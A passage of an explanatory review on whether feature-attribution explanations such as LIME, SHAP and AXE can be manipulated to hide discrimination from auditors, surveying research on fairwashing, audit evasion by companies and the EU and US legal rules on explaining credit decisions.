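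In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) combined LIME and SHAP by multiplying each feature's two scores. They tested this on COMPAS against attackers with a built-in check for artificial inputs, and varied the quality of that check, measured by its F1 score, where 1 is perfect. The combined explanations stayed more than 80% accurate until the F1 score reached about 0.75, and then got worse gradually. LIME alone began to fail at around 0.7, so the gain is small.

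Real attackers probably do better than an F1 score of 0.75. In Carmichael and Scheirer's experiments, the attacker's check was 99% accurate on LIME's copies and 71% to 85% accurate on SHAP's. These figures are balanced accuracy rather than F1, but they suggest that an attacker could easily reach the range where SHLIME starts to fail. Chauhan and colleagues also reused checks built for LIME and for SHAP, and they acknowledge that a fair test would need one built for SHLIME.

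Multiplying the LIME and SHAP scores also has a drawback, because a successful attack can push LIME's score for race to exactly zero, which makes the product zero whatever the SHAP score is. Chauhan and colleagues chose to multiply partly because they took SHAP scores to lie between 0 and 1, but SHAP scores can be negative. If both methods give a feature a negative score, meaning that it counts against the defendant, the product is positive.

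### Testing explanations on real decisions

An auditor can avoid artificial inputs by using AXE, a test that Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*. It measures how well the features an explanation ranks highest predict the model's decisions on real cases. If an explanation ranks income first, the test finds the real applicants with the most similar incomes and uses the model's decisions on them to predict the decision being explained. The explanation's score is the accuracy of these predictions.

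This would expose the bank. In the loan example, gender determines every decision, so an explanation that ranks gender first scores 100%. One that ranks taxes first would score no better than 50% if half the applicants are women and income doesn't depend on gender. The scores don't depend on the model's slopes or its answers to impossible applicants, so a manipulated model that makes the same decisions as the original on real data gets the same scores.

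Rawal and colleagues tried AXE on ten models built with the attack on LIME and SHAP. AXE scored explanations that named the protected attribute between 0.955 and 1, and those that named a decoy between 0.68 and 0.765, so it preferred the correct explanation every time. Two older tests, which change the features an explanation ranks high or low and measure the effect on the output, were right for seven and three of the ten models. They rely on artificial inputs much as LIME does, so an attack on LIME can fool them too. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* repeats the perfect result and calls AXE "invulnerable to this attack".

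The experiment was easy, though, because the models based their decisions only on the protected attribute, so that attribute was bound to predict them almost perfectly. Rawal and colleagues also wrote the competing explanations by hand. AXE grades explanations but doesn't produce them, so an auditor whose method returns only misleading explanations has to think of testing gender as an alternative.

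Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) turn the idea into an explanation method in *Rule of Thumb*. They fit one simple model to decisions the system has already made, hiding random sets of features during fitting so that each feature's score reflects how much it helps to predict the decision when others are missing. The method sends no new queries to the system, whereas by default SHAP needs 500 for each explanation and LIME 5,000. They describe it as invulnerable to the adversarial attacks that affect other methods. That is fair for attacks that depend on recognising artificial queries, but an auditor still has to trust the record of decisions, which a dishonest company could falsify.

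Both methods are true to the data, so they have the same trouble with proxies as projection. AXE gives the same score to gender and to a form of address that always matches it. *Rule of Thumb* can score facts that the model never received, which its developers present as an advantage. An auditor can use the method to check whether race predicts a hiring model's choices when race is not among the inputs. A high score would not show that the model inferred anyone's race, since race might just be correlated with something else that the model uses.

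AXE could also miss discrimination that affects few people. Suppose income settles 95% of a bank's decisions and gender settles the remaining 5%. An explanation that ranks income first would score at least about 95%, while one that ranks gender first would score not much above 50%. Ranking income first would be correct, but it would not reveal that some women lost out in borderline cases. Rawal and colleagues describe a version of AXE that uses longer lists of features and might detect gender's effect, but their experiment on manipulated models used only the top feature.

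## What can explanations prove in an audit, a fairness certificate or a legal notice?

A developer looking for faults in its own model has no reason to deceive itself, but a company under audit may gain from a misleading explanation. An attribution method that works well for the developer can therefore be poor evidence for an auditor. Anders's later work is about developers examining their own models.

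### Explanations as a debugging tool

In his doctoral thesis, *Debugging Learning Algorithms Understanding and Correcting Machine Learning Models* (Anders, 2024), Anders looks for "Clever Hans" behaviour, in which a model gives right answers for the wrong reasons. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions. *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*, an article from the Berlin research institute Fraunhofer HHI, recounts a well-known case in which a network recognised horses by a copyright watermark common in horse photographs. Accuracy tests can't reveal this fault if the test photographs carry the same watermark, but an attribution map can reveal it by giving the watermark a high score.

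Anders used layer-wise relevance propagation to examine a network trained on video and found signs that it relied on a side effect of how the data had been prepared, which helped him improve the model. He then partly automated the search for such faults and developed two ways to confirm and reduce them. Because the search depends on attributions, Anders treats their manipulability as a weakness of the process in his thesis, and offers a way to make them more robust.

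In the BIFOLD interview *How to remove biases from neural networks*, Anders said that large data sets "can easily contain biases we are unaware of". He described his work as finding out whether networks have learned such biases and removing them "without completely retraining the model". He didn't mention audits or dishonest developers.

This is consistent with the 2020 paper's warning against treating explanations as proof. A developer who suspects that the network relies on the watermark can cover it up and check whether the network still recognises the horse, so a misleading explanation only wastes some time. An auditor who accepts the explanation as proof doesn't run this test.

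### The case against explanations as proof

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative settings, such as debugging, from adversarial ones, such as a dispute between a bank and a customer it has refused. They argue that explanations fail there even if nobody tampers with the model, because the bank can choose among many plausible explanations.

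They show this on standard data sets, where four explanation methods, applied to the same prediction by the same model, ranked the 12 features very differently. They also found more than 100 counterfactual explanations (changes to a person's data that would have reversed the decision) for each person in the German Credit data set. Two different models agreed on 94% of their predictions about diabetes patients, yet SHAP could explain a shared prediction quite differently for each model. A bank could try out methods, settings and models until it found a convenient explanation, and an inspector would find no attack to object to.

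Much of this evidence consists of charts for a few people, so it doesn't measure how often explanations disagree badly. A regulator could also prescribe the method, its settings and its reference data, which would remove much of the bank's choice. But the bank would still choose the model, and Anders and his colleagues showed how to manipulate the explanations that a prescribed method produces.

Bordt and colleagues also argue that a complicated model has no unique, true reason for a decision. This is plausible for an open question like "why was I refused?", but a narrower question, such as whether the same applicant would have got the loan as a man, has a definite answer. They advise examiners to test for such discrimination directly and ignore the explanation, since checking an explanation already requires querying the model.

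Popoola and Sheppard go further and call post-hoc methods "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness", where procedural fairness means that the reasoning behind decisions doesn't depend on a person's protected group. Their argument covers methods that see only a model's inputs and outputs, and it relies on the kind of two-part model that Slack and colleagues built.

This works only if the company can tell the auditor's inputs from those of real customers. That is often easy with LIME's artificial copies, but not with a method that relies only on decisions already made about real people. The argument also doesn't cover methods that use the model's weights. It is still a good reason not to issue certificates, since a certificate also covers cases that nobody has tested.

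When auditors rely on explanations, a passed audit shows only that this particular test found no unfairness. Popoola and Sheppard write that such auditors get "a lower bound on procedural fairness, never a certificate". This overstates what the audit proves, because a lower bound would guarantee that the model is at least that fair.

They nonetheless call explanation audits useful and necessary. A good argument for keeping these audits is that a company has no motive to manipulate its model so that the explanation shows discrimination. A high score for gender is therefore a strong reason to investigate, but a low score provides little reassurance.

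Wojciech Samek, who helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation, is more optimistic. He compares a neural network to an airliner, whose engineers must document the function and reliability of every part. His group's SemanticLens is designed to document every neuron in the same way, and Fraunhofer HHI calls this a decisive step towards auditable AI. The article doesn't discuss developers who want to hide a fault in their model.

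### How explanations do when nobody is cheating

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested whether explanations reveal faults that nobody has tried to hide. They compared 24 abnormal image classifiers with 12 normal ones of the same design. An explanation method counted as detecting a fault if the abnormal network's explanations for 50 images stood out more than those of any normal network.

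The methods caught nearly all the grossly abnormal networks, but most of those networks also had visibly lower accuracy. The methods did much worse on subtle faults. In the table, a backdoor is a hidden pattern that makes the network fail when it appears in an image, and a false cue is a class number printed on training images. Caricatures are synthetic images that exaggerate what a layer of the network responds to. The other four methods are attribution methods.

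| Method | Backdoor | False cue | One class missing from training | Blurred faces in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 4 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Caricatures | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 |

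A network trained without backpack photographs misclassified every backpack, so testing it on such photographs would have exposed a fault that all five methods missed. An auditor would also rarely have a dozen normal networks for comparison.

Attributions did better at a different task, identifying which images made a backdoored network behave abnormally. In Denain and Steinhardt's tests, the four attribution methods scored between 94% and 100%, where 50% is guessing. That helps an auditor who already has some images containing the trigger.

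Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, give a mathematical reason for caution. Their main theorem covers methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, with two properties:

- The scores add up to the difference between the applicant's result and a baseline result, as SHAP's do.
- If the model simply adds up separate contributions from each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own contribution.

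Suppose an applicant asks whether a slightly higher income would help her. In one model it would, and in another it would hurt. Because the scores also depend on how a model treats people far from her, each model can be shaped out there so that income gets the same score in both. The score then can't tell her which model she faces. For any test based only on such scores,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

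Sensitivity and specificity are the test's worst-case rates of correct answers for the two kinds of model. If the test just flips a coin, the two rates add up to exactly 1.

The theorem is about the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

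The theorem doesn't apply to linear models such as the bank's, and it assumes features that can take more than a few values. The experiments left out categorical features. A fairness auditor can therefore learn more from the results about income than about gender recorded as one of two values.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient correctly shows whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change in one feature. This is compatible with the manipulation theorem, because the change may be impossible for any real applicant.

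They recommend instead deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. They consider a model whose output never changes by more than its input does, and ask whether changing a feature by up to 5% changes the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random queries have a 92% chance of detecting such an effect for a single feature. When ten features are changed together, it takes about 20,000 queries to raise the chance above 90%.

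### What an auditor can do instead

In the loan example, the auditor can change an applicant's gender and run the model again. Gender has a weight of 0.9, so changing its value from −1 to 1 raises the score by 1.8 before the final sigmoid function turns it into a probability. The increase is the same in the original and the manipulated model, because the added terms involve only income and taxes. For the woman with an income of 0.5, the score rises from −0.85 to 0.95, which changes the decision from a refusal to a loan.

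Popoola and Sheppard's proposed audit also flips the protected attribute, but it compares the two explanations instead of the two decisions. The loan model's gradient is the same for everyone, so this step would find no difference between gradient explanations. An earlier step in their audit, which compares outcomes by group, would catch the bank.

The flip test fails if the bank has moved the weight from gender to the form of address, unless the auditor changes both fields together. Real data may contain many such proxies, and nobody can list them all. Flipping one field can also create an unusual applicant, and a model with a built-in check could recognise that applicant and treat them fairly.

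An auditor with records of real decisions can compare approval rates for men and women without querying the model. At the bank, every applicant of one sex is approved and every applicant of the other is rejected. A smaller gap may have causes other than discrimination, such as different incomes. Equal approval rates also don't show that the bank treats similar men and women alike.

The figures are reliable only if the decisions used to calculate them are. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, point out that companies often know about an audit in advance and can give the auditor different answers from those their customers get. They prove that a company which knows what answers the auditor would find plausible can always look both fair and honest. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) reaches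 a similar result for an auditor who has only one official interface, and concludes that such an audit shows that the interface complies, not that the platform does.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest that the auditor keep a private set of cases with known correct answers. A company that changes its answers to look fair will get more of these cases wrong, which limits how much unfairness it can hide. This method seems easier to use for content moderation, where people can label posts, than for loans, where nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

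An auditor who inspected only the weights would learn little about the networks that Anders and his colleagues retrained, but honest training records would show that someone had trained them towards a chosen explanation. Bordt and colleagues warn that such an inspection takes many skilled people and may be impossible for a system built by a large team. The inspection also doesn't show whether the company chose an ordinary-looking model because its explanations were convenient.

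*Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for detecting fairwashing, in which a company explains an unfair model with a simpler, fairer stand-in. The method compares how well the stand-in reproduces the real model's decisions for each group. If the real model refuses many women and the stand-in accepts them, the stand-in's errors will differ between women and men. A large difference suggests fairwashing.

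They also tested the detector against a company that knows about it. On the COMPAS data, one model had a gap of 0.214 between two groups' rates of positive decisions. With a detection threshold of 0.2, the company could present a stand-in with no gap and pass. With a threshold of 0.1, the fairest stand-in that passed still had a gap of 0.107, so the company could hide half the unfairness. This result is more modest than the paper suggests by calling the detector robust.

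Garcia Bourrée and colleagues object that the company knows what the detector compares and can adjust its answers. That is less of a problem if customers supply the decisions they received, as Shamsabadi and colleagues propose. But the detector covers only one definition of fairness, equal rates of positive decisions. It also doesn't examine attribution scores, so it can't detect the manipulation that Anders and his colleagues describe.

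### What the law requires

European and American law both give people some right to an explanation of a credit decision, but neither makes anyone test these explanations routinely.

Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a 2023 ruling means that a credit score itself counts as such a decision if the lender or seller relies heavily on it.

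Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the EU's Court of Justice would have to settle how much explanation the regulation requires. The court gave an important part of the answer in February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), an operator refused a customer the contract, which cost ten euros a month, after an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good. Agence Europe's *A clear explanation must accompany any decision* reports that Austrian courts had already found that Dun & Bradstreet failed to explain the logic of the check clearly.

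In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (CJEU, 2025), the court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. It may be enough to say how the result would have changed if the personal data had been different, but handing over a complicated formula is not enough. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), adds that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

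The words "actually applied" imply that the explanation must be true. Even a correctly calculated chart would be hard to defend if it attributed a refusal to taxes when gender decided it. The court also prefers that the company say what would have changed the result, which is close to the flip test, although the company chooses which changes to mention.

Nobody has to check the explanation before the customer receives it. Data protection authorities can investigate, and the customer can complain or go to court. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed procedure. The authority or court could use it to compare the explanation with the model, but its purpose is to weigh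 secrecy against access, not to look for manipulation.

The EU's AI Act classes most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output. This protects a bank that buys a scoring system more directly than it protects the bank's customers. Article 86, which was not in the draft that Bordt and colleagues examined, gives affected people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides that right.

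Neither article expressly requires the explanation to be accurate, though a false one could hardly be meaningful. Developers of credit-scoring systems generally assess their own compliance. Authorities can demand documentation and training data, and, under stricter conditions, source code. They don't have to test each explanation.

Most of this is not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to credit scoring. It is less clear whether the delay covers Article 86, which is in a different chapter but applies only to high-risk systems.

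US credit law is the most explicit about accuracy. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them. Under the official commentary, these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason. A notice that listed only income and taxes would break this rule if gender decided the case. Adding gender to the notice wouldn't make the refusal legal, because the Act also forbids lenders to discriminate by sex.

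The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the regulation, warned in a footnote to its Circular 2022-03 that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model. It added that lenders must be able to validate them, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give accurate reasons comes from the regulation and doesn't depend on the circular. Lenders validate the explanations themselves, and although regulators may examine their work and applicants may sue, no independent party has to test the explanations.

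The circular concerns inaccurate explanations. Like the GDPR and the AI Act, it doesn't mention models that someone has altered to make their explanations misleading.

### Has anyone been caught?

None of the research discussed here documents a real company altering a model to mislead an attribution method. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite two cases involving Meta as evidence that companies may behave differently under audit. In one, researchers found inconsistencies in data the company gave them. In the other, critics found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during a study of political polarisation. Neither case involved explanations, and a discrepancy doesn't prove an intention to deceive.

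The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that companies don't manipulate explanations. A successful manipulation would produce an ordinary-looking explanation, and nobody is required to investigate further.
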